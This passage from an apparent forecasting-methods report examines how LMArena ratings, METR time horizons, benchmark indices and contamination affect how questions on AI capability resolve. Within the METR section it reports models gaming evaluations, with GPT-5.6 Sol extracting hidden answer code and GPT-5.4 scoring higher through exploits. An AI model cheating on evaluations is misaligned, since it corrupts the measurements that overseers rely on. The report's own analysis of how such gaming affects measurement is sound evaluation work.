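Votes against other opponents help too, because the method can compare models that were never paired directly. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. Each gap is about 70.4 points, so A is about 141 points above C, and the formula predicts that A would win 69% of votes against C.

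### Why 1500 is a poor threshold

The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every model's rating would not change the predicted chances. Votes therefore can't establish whether the best model should be rated 1500 or 1600, and Arena has to choose the zero point.

A model's rating can also change when its opponents change. In the example above, suppose that A and C are now compared directly and split 100 votes evenly. No set of ratings fits all three results exactly, so the regression finds the closest fit, and A's lead over B shrinks from 70 points to about 23. This happens even though A still has 60% of the same votes against B. Real models have strengths and weaknesses that produce smaller inconsistencies of this kind, so adding or removing opponents can change the rating gaps between the remaining models.

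Arena also keeps changing which votes count and how much. In July 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it filtered out around 10% of votes because they came from heavily repeated prompts. Later that month it revised the weights that keep frequently shown models from counting too heavily, which widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties. In September it dropped votes from users with statistically odd voting patterns.

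Arena made a larger change in May 2026, when it started counting votes from ordinary one-model chats, 10% of which it had been turning into comparisons between two models. These votes involve longer and harder prompts and more programming than the rest. Arena found that the voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies in the chat. It added a regression term to correct for each bias. It also planned to add the votes collected since March, and warned that this might slightly shift older models' scores.

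All this makes ratings hard to extrapolate. *What is LMArena actually measuring?* tests an older rule that new models' ratings rise by about 159 points a year. The rule predicts a rating of 1406 for GPT-5's release date in August 2025, but two versions of GPT-5 had 1430 and 1442. Progress may have sped up, but Arena had also changed its methods since the rule came out, and the two explanations are hard to separate. At 159 points a year, a change of method that raised the top ratings by 20 points would look like more than six weeks of progress.

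People still trade on fixed ratings. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* reproduces the rules of a 2026 market with five thresholds and about $95,000 in volume. The market resolves on the score column of the text leaderboard, and its rules don't cover a change in the rating method.

A better question would ask about a gap, such as whether any model will lead a named older model by at least 100 points. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of decided votes against the older model, which voters could check. The older model would have to stay in the calculation, and the writer should still specify which version of the leaderboard to use.

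### Why first place is hard to settle

A question about which model ranks first avoids the zero-point problem, because adding the same number to every rating doesn't change the order. But the top ratings are often too close to tell which model is better.

Arena now publishes two kinds of rank. The raw rank orders models by rating, with no ties. The rank spread uses the confidence intervals around the ratings to give a range from a model's best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals have upper ends above its lower end. The ratings below are for Google's three leading models on November 24, 2026. The intervals of seven points either way are assumed for illustration, and the calculation ignores lower-rated models.

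| Model | Rating | Assumed interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1539 | 1532–1546 | 1 | 1–2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1528 | 1521–1535 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1523 | 1516–1530 | 3 | 2–3 |

With intervals this wide, a model that is truly five points better than its rival would score below it about 16% of the time, if the errors are independent.

A question about which company leads LMArena can resolve differently from one day to the next. In November 2024, a Gemini model took first place on the 14th, a ChatGPT model replaced it on the 20th, and a newer Gemini model regained the lead for Google on the 21st.

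Question writers also have to specify which leaderboard they will use. Arena has separate ones for text, images, web search and several kinds of programming, and the text leaderboard is divided into categories. In October 2025 Arena tightened its rule for the coding category, removing prompts that only looked like code, and applied the new rule to old votes too. Categories also depend on the AI model that sorts the prompts. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, a sharp drop in the share of "instruction following" prompts was largely due to a change of sorting model.

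The most important choice for the markets is style control. Voters tend to like long answers with headings and lists, so a model can gain votes through presentation. Style control adds these features to the regression. In simplified form, with β for a model's strength and z for the length and formatting of its answer,

log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + γ(z_A − z_B)

The coefficient γ measures how much voters reward presentation, and the corrected rating uses only β. When Arena introduced the correction in 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

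Style control has since become the default view. Accrue's copy of a December 2025 market, *Which company has top AI model end of December?*, already described it as the default. The main monthly markets use ratings without style control, so a trader who opens the leaderboard and doesn't change the view sees the wrong ratings. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 1528 with style control in late October 2026 and at 1539 four weeks later, apparently without style control. A threshold of 1530 falls between the two, though new votes may account for some of the gap.

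The choice of view may also have mattered when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* reported at launch that GPT-5 was first on the text leaderboard. At the end of the month, a Gemini model was first in the uncorrected view, and the market resolved to Google. The three weeks of votes in between could also have changed the order.

### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

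A rating also depends on how many versions of a model its developer tried first. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Many of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear too rarely.

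"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some developers tested many variants privately and published the rating of only one. It counted ten private variants from Google between January and March 2025, and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. The highest of several ratings is on average too high, as is the best of several benchmark runs. Two identical copies of a Cohere model, entered as a test, received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different variants of a larger model received 1059 and 1097. In a simulation, choosing the best of 20 variants raised the rating by about 50 points.

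Arena disputed much of this. It pointed out that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, and that any provider could test variants if there was capacity. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply, mainly objects that the simulation draws ratings from a bell curve whose width determines the result. Arena estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

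Arena's number looks about right for identical variants. Against equally strong opponents, a rating based on n votes has a standard error of roughly 347/√n points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The luckiest of 50 identical entries would come out about 14 points too high. But developers test variants that differ, and if they try different styles and publish the one that voters like best, most of its advantage remains when new people vote. Arena regards that as a benefit, because the site helps companies find their best model. Willison (2025), a software developer who had followed these disputes on his blog, objected that letting companies drop the lower scores encourages them to game the leaderboard and hides useful information about the other variants.

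Even a temporary 11-point gain is large for a monthly market, since it equals Carbon's lead over Argon in the table above. In September 2025 Arena began marking the scores of privately tested models as "preliminary" until enough votes arrive after release. A market that resolves from the leaderboard a few days after a launch could still pay out based on a preliminary score.

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed some developers' models far more often than others. On their busiest days, the most-shown models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of votes, while the maximum for the small developer Reka was 3.3%. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models together. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that open models account for 40.9%.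 Singh and colleagues' figure for open models rises to 38.6%, close to Arena's, if it includes the 8.9% they give for fully open-source models.

More appearances make a model's rating more precise and can also give its developer more of the prompts that voters write. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge. The objection is fair, and we can't tell from this result how many points the same training would add with human voters.

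The clearest case of a misleading entry is Llama 4 Maverick. It reached second place in early April 2025, and users who tried the model couldn't see why. Meta had entered "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version customised to appeal to human voters, but had released a different version to the public. In a statement Willison quotes, Arena said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena released more than 2,000 of the votes for inspection, added the public version and updated its policies. A forecasting question about Meta's rank that week could have resolved on a model that nobody outside Meta could download. Requiring the ranked version to be publicly available would have prevented this.

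### How the monthly markets pay out

Polymarket's contracts on which company has the best AI model drew about $36 million in December 2025, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026). Kalshi's version is much smaller. Both use the text leaderboard without style control, but their rules for December 2026 differ in several ways:

| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
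| What the trader picks | One named model | A company |
| Check on December 31 | 10 a.m. Eastern Time | Noon Eastern Time |
| Column | Rank (UB) | Rank |
| Ties | Higher rating, then more votes, then earlier release | Unrounded rating, then alphabetical order of companies |

Rank (UB) appears to be the best possible rank, which several models can share. The two columns nearly always give the same winner. No interval can lie entirely above that of the highest-rated model, so that model always has a best possible rank of one, and Kalshi's first tie-break then selects it. The confidence intervals have no effect on who gets paid, so a one-point lead has the same result as a fifty-point lead.

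Exact ties are very unlikely when a market uses unrounded ratings, but rounding makes them more likely. If two models are equally good and the difference between their ratings has a standard error of five points, their rounded ratings will match about 8% of the time. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* records that Polymarket broke ties alphabetically in October 2025, so Google would have won a tie with xAI. Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* copies a market on single models that broke ties alphabetically by full model name, which put "claude-opus-4-6" ahead of "claude-opus-4-6-thinking".

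Polymarket's contracts name a company and Kalshi's name a model, and this is the difference that has affected payouts. In July 2026, Polymarket paid traders who had picked Anthropic, while every listed model settled No on Kalshi, in a market with almost $1.7 million in volume. A trader who correctly expected Anthropic to finish first and bought any Claude contract on Kalshi lost the whole stake.

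The split probably occurred because a new model joined the leaderboard shortly before the check. Arena added Claude Opus 5 to the text leaderboard on July 27, four days before the check, and one of its settings won Kalshi's market the following month. The same split happened in September and October, which also had late additions. Claude Opus 5.5 joined on September 25. Gemini 4 Carbon was still not in Arena's log of new models on October 26, but it led the style-controlled view by October 28. DeFi Rate doesn't identify the models that came first in the three months with a split, so this explanation is inferred from the dates.

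Picking the right model may not be enough, because a market can list its effort settings separately. In late August, traders on Polymarket's *Best AI model on August 31?* gave 53% to "claude-opus-5-high" and 45% to "claude-opus-5-max", two effort settings of one model. Kalshi's August market paid out on "max". Polymarket's market also had an "Other" option, which had fallen to about 1% by then. An equivalent contract on Kalshi in July would have let traders bet on a model that wasn't yet listed.

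## Composite indices and time horizons that are re-estimated

OpenAI's o3 has had at least three published time horizons. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which gives o3 about 110 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists 94 minutes on an old set of tasks and 121 on a new one. A question about whether o3's time horizon exceeded two hours could have resolved No if it closed in the months before the 121-minute estimate and Yes if it closed afterwards, even though o3 had not changed.

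A time horizon is an estimate from a statistical model, much like an Arena rating. Its maintainers can change it by adding tasks or correcting the calculation, sometimes without running the AI system again. Indices that combine many benchmarks into one number have the same weakness.

### How METR estimates a horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. It isn't the time the AI spends working. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

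METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length. If one person needs four hours and another needs nine, the task counts as √(4 × 9) = 6 hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it estimates the length. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

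The next step is to fit a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula. In slightly rearranged form, the chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable, and gives each task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives

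80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If the 50% horizon h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes when the slope β is 0.6 and three hours when β is 1. Anyone forecasting the 80% horizon is therefore also forecasting the slope, which is hard to estimate.

Because of the slope, better results can also lower a model's 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, occasionally failed very easy tasks. As an experiment, METR changed the model's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve fell more steeply on long ones.

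### New tasks and a corrected calculation

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. It added 73, removed 15 and updated 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. It also moved to different testing software and re-estimated 14 models. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a GPT-4 version from late 2023 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals, but a question on whether GPT-5's horizon exceeded three hours would have resolved "no" under the old estimate and "yes" under the new one.

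The March 3 correction involved no new runs. METR's software had penalised steep slopes, a common technique called regularization, which made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons. A 20% cut, such as from 15 hours to 12, cancels nearly six weeks of progress if horizons double every four months. Opus 4.6 had been on METR's page for only eleven days, so a question about its horizon could have resolved differently in February than in March.

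METR then tried other reasonable choices. The table shows what some of them do to the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6.

| Calculation | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

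METR doesn't claim that any of the lower figures is the right one, and says that reasonable choices generally give estimates within its confidence interval. But that interval is very wide. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives it as 5 to 66 hours and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the original paper's main authors had already complained that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

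### Too few long tasks

Estimates for the strongest models are especially uncertain because METR has few tasks that are hard enough for them. To find where a model's success drops to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. None is longer than 30 hours. *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar criticism of the first set, which had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the time horizons of the leading models of 2025 fell. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the larger, 228-task set "now nearly saturated".

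On May 8 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It had added no newer model by August. METR publishes a horizon for a public model only once it has an estimate it considers reliable, so the record on the page can stay the same for months while models improve.

GPT-5.6 Sol shows how bad the problem had become by June. When METR (2026) tested this OpenAI model, it detected more cheating than for any public model it had evaluated on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with such attempts:

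| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so little data constrained the curve. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. An AI-generated news item, Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, reports a milder case from earlier in the year, in which GPT-5.4 scored 5.7 hours under the standard method and 13 hours if exploits count.

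A question with a 24-hour threshold would resolve No for GPT-5.6 Sol under the standard method and Yes under the other two. A moderator might also reject all three estimates because METR doesn't trust them. The simplest rule would be to count only estimates that METR adds to its main page. Naming Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* as a fallback wouldn't help, because Epoch AI takes its figures directly from METR.

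### Forecasts for the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to predict the best 80% time horizon by the end of 2026, and the median forecasts were near 3.4 hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May. At a doubling time of four months, closing the remaining 18-minute gap would take about 16 days.

They are also well within the uncertainty of the method. METR found that other reasonable curves could as much as double recent models' 80% horizons. A commenter on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical critique on LessWrong, argues that estimates of 80% horizons are already "very prior-driven", meaning they depend mostly on assumptions made before looking at the data. With a different curve, Mythos Preview might have passed 3.4 hours in May, or a later model might still be below it.

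METR published a new set of results on November 20, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), relying on reporting by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months.

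If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the forecasts of 3.4 hours were probably too low, because the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was about a tenth of its 50% horizon, and the same ratio would give Astra an 80% horizon of about four hours. But METR measured Mythos Preview on the older tasks, so the new tasks could account for part of any difference between it and Astra. A question written before the update should say whether results on a later set of tasks count.

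Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, made her predictions for 2026 when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon, at about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she writes that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that her software engineering forecasts already felt much too conservative a month later.

METR's change of tasks in January also affected the trend. The table projects a five-hour horizon one year ahead using each doubling time METR gives.

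| Period used for the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Horizon after a year | Doubling time, new tasks | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 18 hours | 196.5 days | 18 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 23 hours | 130.8 days | 35 hours |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 51 hours | 88.6 days | 87 hours |

(METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the figure for new tasks since 2019 still uses their old horizons.)

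The new tasks alone would have led a forecaster using the trend since 2024 to raise the projection from 51 hours to 87, without any news about a new model. Cotra later predicted more than 100 hours by the end of the year, and warned that the concept of a time horizon starts to break down at that length. Astra's reported horizon of a working week is twice what the long-run trend implied and less than half of her revised forecast, with a month left in the year.

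### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from dozens of benchmarks. Epoch AI gives each AI model a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope α. It chooses these values so that the following formula matches the actual scores as closely as possible:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The approach resembles Arena's, except that it matches models against tests instead of each other. It too can compare two models indirectly, even if they have no test in common. Epoch AI then sets the scale by giving fixed values to two reference models, including 150 for GPT-5.

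Because Epoch AI estimates all the values together, new results can change an old model's score. It listed OpenAI's o1 at 142.3 in one edition of its table and 142.7 in a later one. That revision could have changed the answer to a question with a threshold of 142.5 from No to Yes, but it is small compared with METR's. The best ECI score rises by roughly 14 points a year, so 0.4 points is about ten days of progress.

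Some AI companies keep their own versions of the ECI. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that scores on OpenAI's version have grown by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 a year since late 2024 on Epoch AI's. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's scores on its own version, the AECI, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different periods and Anthropic's covers only its own models. A question about "the ECI" should still name Epoch AI's public table. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) notes that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra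 were at the top of that table in November.

Some people also use the ECI to estimate time horizons for models that METR hasn't measured. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI to argue that such extrapolations greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. If this is right, an inferred horizon would be a poor substitute for a measured one.

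### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The company Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method for its index, taking a weighted average of scores on tests it runs itself. When it changes the tests or their weights, every model's average can change. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on one version of the index and 53 on version 4.3, which Artificial Analysis introduced on September 7, four days after OpenAI began releasing the model.

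A drop of that size doesn't require many changes. In a hypothetical average of ten equally weighted tests, replacing a test on which a model scores 95% with one on which it scores 15% lowers the average by eight points. A question on whether any model would score 60 by the end of 2026 would already have resolved Yes on the earlier version. On the new version, the best score at the end of September was 58, for Claude Opus 5.5.

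### Whether an index can outlive its tests

The ECI offers some protection against the loss of a test. If people stop running SWE-bench Verified, for example, Epoch AI can estimate new models' capabilities from the remaining tests, and the old results still link earlier models to the same scale. The Artificial Analysis index can also continue after losing a test, but a threshold set on the old version may mean something different on the new one.

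Neither index distinguishes well between strong models when they score near the maximum on most of the tests. In the ECI formula, raising a score from 98% to 99% on one test implies as large a gain in capability as raising it from 50% to about 67%. A few errors in the answer key can then noticeably change a model's estimated capability, unless harder tests carry enough weight in the estimate.

An index also needs a maintainer, which may be the same organisation that runs some of the underlying tests. Epoch AI is responsible for both FrontierMath and the ECI. METR's time horizon includes tasks from its own RE-Bench, and those tasks accounted for most of the gap between the public and private results for Opus 4.6. If METR or Epoch AI ran short of money or staff, a question could lose both the index and some of its underlying tests.

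Asking about the gap between two models' Arena ratings works reasonably well, but asking about the ratio of their time horizons is less reliable. Opus 4.5 had 2.1 times GPT-5's horizon on METR's old tasks but only 1.5 times on the new ones. A question writer could instead specify the set of tasks and the version of METR's published analysis code, so that a later correction wouldn't change the answer. But most of the tasks are private, and the question would still depend on METR running new models on the old set after adopting a better one.

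## Contamination: when the answers are in the training data

Claude Opus 4.6 had a much shorter time horizon on METR's private tasks alone than on the full set. One of several possible causes is that some of the public tasks were in its training data. A memorised answer earns the same credit as a solved problem, so memorisation can raise a score above a forecast's threshold.

### What counts as contamination

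Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in the training data. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) counts exact copies, paraphrases, and data from the same distribution, such as another random portion of the same benchmark. The last category is too broad for forecasting, because people and models both learn mathematics by practising on similar problems, and MATH has an official training set.

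*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes into the training data. When developers collect text from the web, they can pick up benchmark files, or blog posts and teaching materials that work through the problems. Sets of example questions and answers can also contain test items, which some developers include on purpose. SWE-bench solutions can also enter through the 12 public software projects the benchmark draws on. Anyone who trains on a recent copy of Django, one of those projects, probably trains on the repaired code, even without downloading SWE-bench.

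Developers can also raise a score by tuning a system to a test, such as by adjusting its answer format or keeping whichever version scores best. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) counts such tuning as contamination. The narrower definition excludes it because no answers enter the training data, and a rule against training on the test wouldn't prevent it.

A model may also look answers up during the test, which is a separate problem from having them in its training data. This depends on the harness, and testers can detect it by reading the record of what the model did. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which presents a newer test of coding agents, describes such a check. Sometimes the task itself contains the answer. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), Aleithan and colleagues found in 2024 that about a third of successful SWE-bench repairs had their solution in the bug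 report or its comments.

### Text overlap and recall

The most direct check for contamination is to search the training data for word sequences that also appear in the test. Developers use this search to delete matching documents before training. It can show exactly which test items leaked, but outsiders rarely have access to the data. It also misses paraphrased copies, as Xiao and Cheng (2026) note in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*.

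Outsiders can instead give a model an item's label, or a fragment of its text, and ask for the rest. OpenAI automated this for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. GPT-5 received each problem's description, original fix and tests, then had 15 turns to get another model to reproduce those details. A judge model rated how much the other model reproduced, and for the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its prompts.

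All three models that OpenAI probed could reproduce some of the material. Given a fragment about usernames, GPT-5.2 reproduced the original fix, including a condition on passwords that the fragment doesn't mention. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment in the code word for word and named its file and method. Gemini 3 Flash Preview recited details of a problem's description and fix from the problem's ID alone.

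This is good evidence that the models had trained on some of the problems, but it doesn't show how many points they gained. OpenAI didn't publish how many fixes each model could reproduce, or how the model scored on those problems compared with the rest. A model may also recite a fix it could have worked out anyway. The best evidence of an effect on the score is one problem, out of 500, whose hidden tests require a parameter called "edit_only". GPT-5.2 solved it, and its written reasoning shows it remembered the parameter from around version 4.1 of Django. The Decoder also pointed out that OpenAI might have a strategic reason to call the test contaminated, since leaks can inflate its rivals' scores.

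*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a different group of models showed leakage. Human experts revealed each problem a little at a time and checked whether the model mentioned details they hadn't yet revealed. Every model showed some sign of leakage on more than 65% of the problems, and on more than 18% it could recall parts of the actual fix or tests. The 18% figure is more convincing, because a model can often guess which file needs repair. *Cross-Context Verification* cites work by Liang and colleagues in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, but also up to 53% of the time on problems outside it.

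### From memorised items to points

If a model has memorised a share m of the items and gets a share a of the others right, its score is

S = m + (1 − m)a

If a model has memorised 10% of a benchmark's items and gets 75% of the rest right, it scores 10 + 67.5 = 77.5%, which crosses a threshold of 77%. Memorising 8% of the items would have been just enough to reach the threshold.

The number of points a leak adds depends on how many of the memorised items the model would have solved without it. A model that has memorised 10% of the items and solves three quarters of the rest gains 2.5 points if the memorised items are about as hard as the others, because it would have solved three quarters of them anyway. It gains ten points if it would have failed all the memorised items, and none if it would have solved them all. With 18% memorised and the same accuracy on the rest, the gain is 4.5 points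 if the memorised items are of average difficulty.

Training on an item doesn't guarantee that the model memorizes it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a small open-weight model trained on three full copies of six tests, mixed with clean material. It averaged 53.3%, compared with 42.5% after a similar amount of clean training. On the 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, its score rose from 21.7% to only 40%. The same model reached 60% after training on 1.2 million clean examples, so more clean data helped more than exposure to the test.

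### Scores before and after the cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date when its training data is supposed to end. If the model does worse on problems published after that date, it may have memorised some of the earlier ones. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on competition problems from before its cutoff than on later ones, with smaller differences for two other models.

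Zhang, Dev and colleagues (*Test of Time*, 2025) tested how reliable this method is. They searched 20,277 mathematics and physics papers, posted over 26 months, for usable theorems, and used a language model to turn the theorems into 1,643 multi-step reasoning questions. Eight models with different cutoffs answered them. On average, accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from papers posted after each model's cutoff than on questions from earlier papers.

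They then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of 400 of the papers. This time all three models they tested did worse after their cutoffs, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. On abstracts from an earlier collection, three other models did worse by 3.5 to 5.3 points. Rewriting the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming test with a known drop after the cutoff, also made the drop disappear. A model can therefore show no drop even when it has trained on the source material, because the questions no longer resemble its training text. A drop may also occur just because the newer problems are harder.

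A model's stated cutoff date can be misleading. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) explains that the date usually describes only the first and most expensive stage of training, and that developers can add newer material later. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a stated cutoff of January 2025 but came out in February 2026, so its training data could include problems from the July 2025 physics olympiad.

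### Building a twin of the test

A cleaner comparison uses a new test that matches the old one, except that models haven't trained on it. The classic example concerns GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The new problems matched the old ones in number of steps and size of answers. When people tried to spot the one new problem among five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new set was no harder for them.

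Models scored up to 8% lower on the twin benchmark than on GSM8K, though the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Phi-2, a small model, lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to lose more, which suggests that memorization explains part of the gap.

Chen and colleagues disguised the existing problems in SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug without changing what the program does. In their example, Django's "QuerySet" becomes "LedgerSuite". The drop in scores ranged from 6.0 points for DeepSeek-v4-Flash to 14.4 points for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The 14.4-point drop comes from the 300 problems with the strongest signs of leakage.

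To check that the disguise doesn't simply make the tasks harder, they tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks from after the model's release. It scored 17.27% both with and without the disguise. This is reassuring but rather weak evidence, because the model had lost about a quarter of its score on SWE-bench Verified, and a proportional drop here would be only four or five tasks.

The disguise also removes legitimate knowledge. A programmer who has used Django for years would be slower if everything in it were renamed, even if they had never seen the fix. In one case the agent submitted the same repair but needed 217 actions instead of 37. The drop of 6 to 14 points therefore includes the effect of losing familiarity with the software as well as the effect of losing memorized answers.

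In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) instead removed suspect problems from the test. They tested whether each model had trained on a software project, then checked whether the fix for each problem was still in the project's code at the model's cutoff. On three open models with known training data, the method separated leaked from clean problems well. The table shows its effect on one system built on GPT-5.

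| Estimated repair time | All problems | Score | Problems left | Score on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 85.1% | 48 | 79.2% |
| 15–60 minutes | 261 | 68.6% | 79 | 67.1% |
| 1–4 hours | 42 | 33.3% | 21 | 23.8% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 33.3% | 1 | 0% |
| Total | 500 | 71.8% | 149 | 64.4% |

The total falls by 7.4 points, but the remaining problems are harder on average. If GPT-5 had solved each group at its original rate, it would have scored 68.7% on them, so the harder mix accounts for 3.1 points of the fall. The other 4.3 points are about one standard error for a score on 149 problems. Leaked fixes probably raised this system's score by a few points at most.

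Older models lost much more. The best result with GPT-4, from 2023, fell by 42.5% of its original value, while the best result with Doubao-Seed, from 2025, fell by 5.2%. One possible reason, based on the formula above, is that a stronger model would have solved more of the leaked problems anyway, so it gains less from having seen them.

### Rankings and thresholds

Contamination does less harm to questions about which model ranks first, as long as all the models have seen the same material. Xiao and Cheng compared 47 older public models on original and reworded items from four tests. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. A model deliberately trained on GSM8K's test problems dropped 17 places when the wording changed, so the method could detect a model with an unusual advantage.

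A model with a later training cutoff can have an advantage because its training data may include the answers. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that models answering forecasting questions were 5 to 26 points more accurate when the outcome predated their cutoff. The models' ranking on all 208 questions had a correlation of only 0.532 with their ranking on the 94 uncontaminated ones. Questions about whether a score will pass a threshold are more vulnerable than questions about rankings, because a leak that helps every model equally raises the record score without changing the ranking.

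### Whether a contaminated score should count

Few threshold questions exclude contaminated scores. The MATH question did, but its rule could exclude OpenAI's best score only because OpenAI had said it trained on test problems. A developer that trained on them by accident might not know it had done so.

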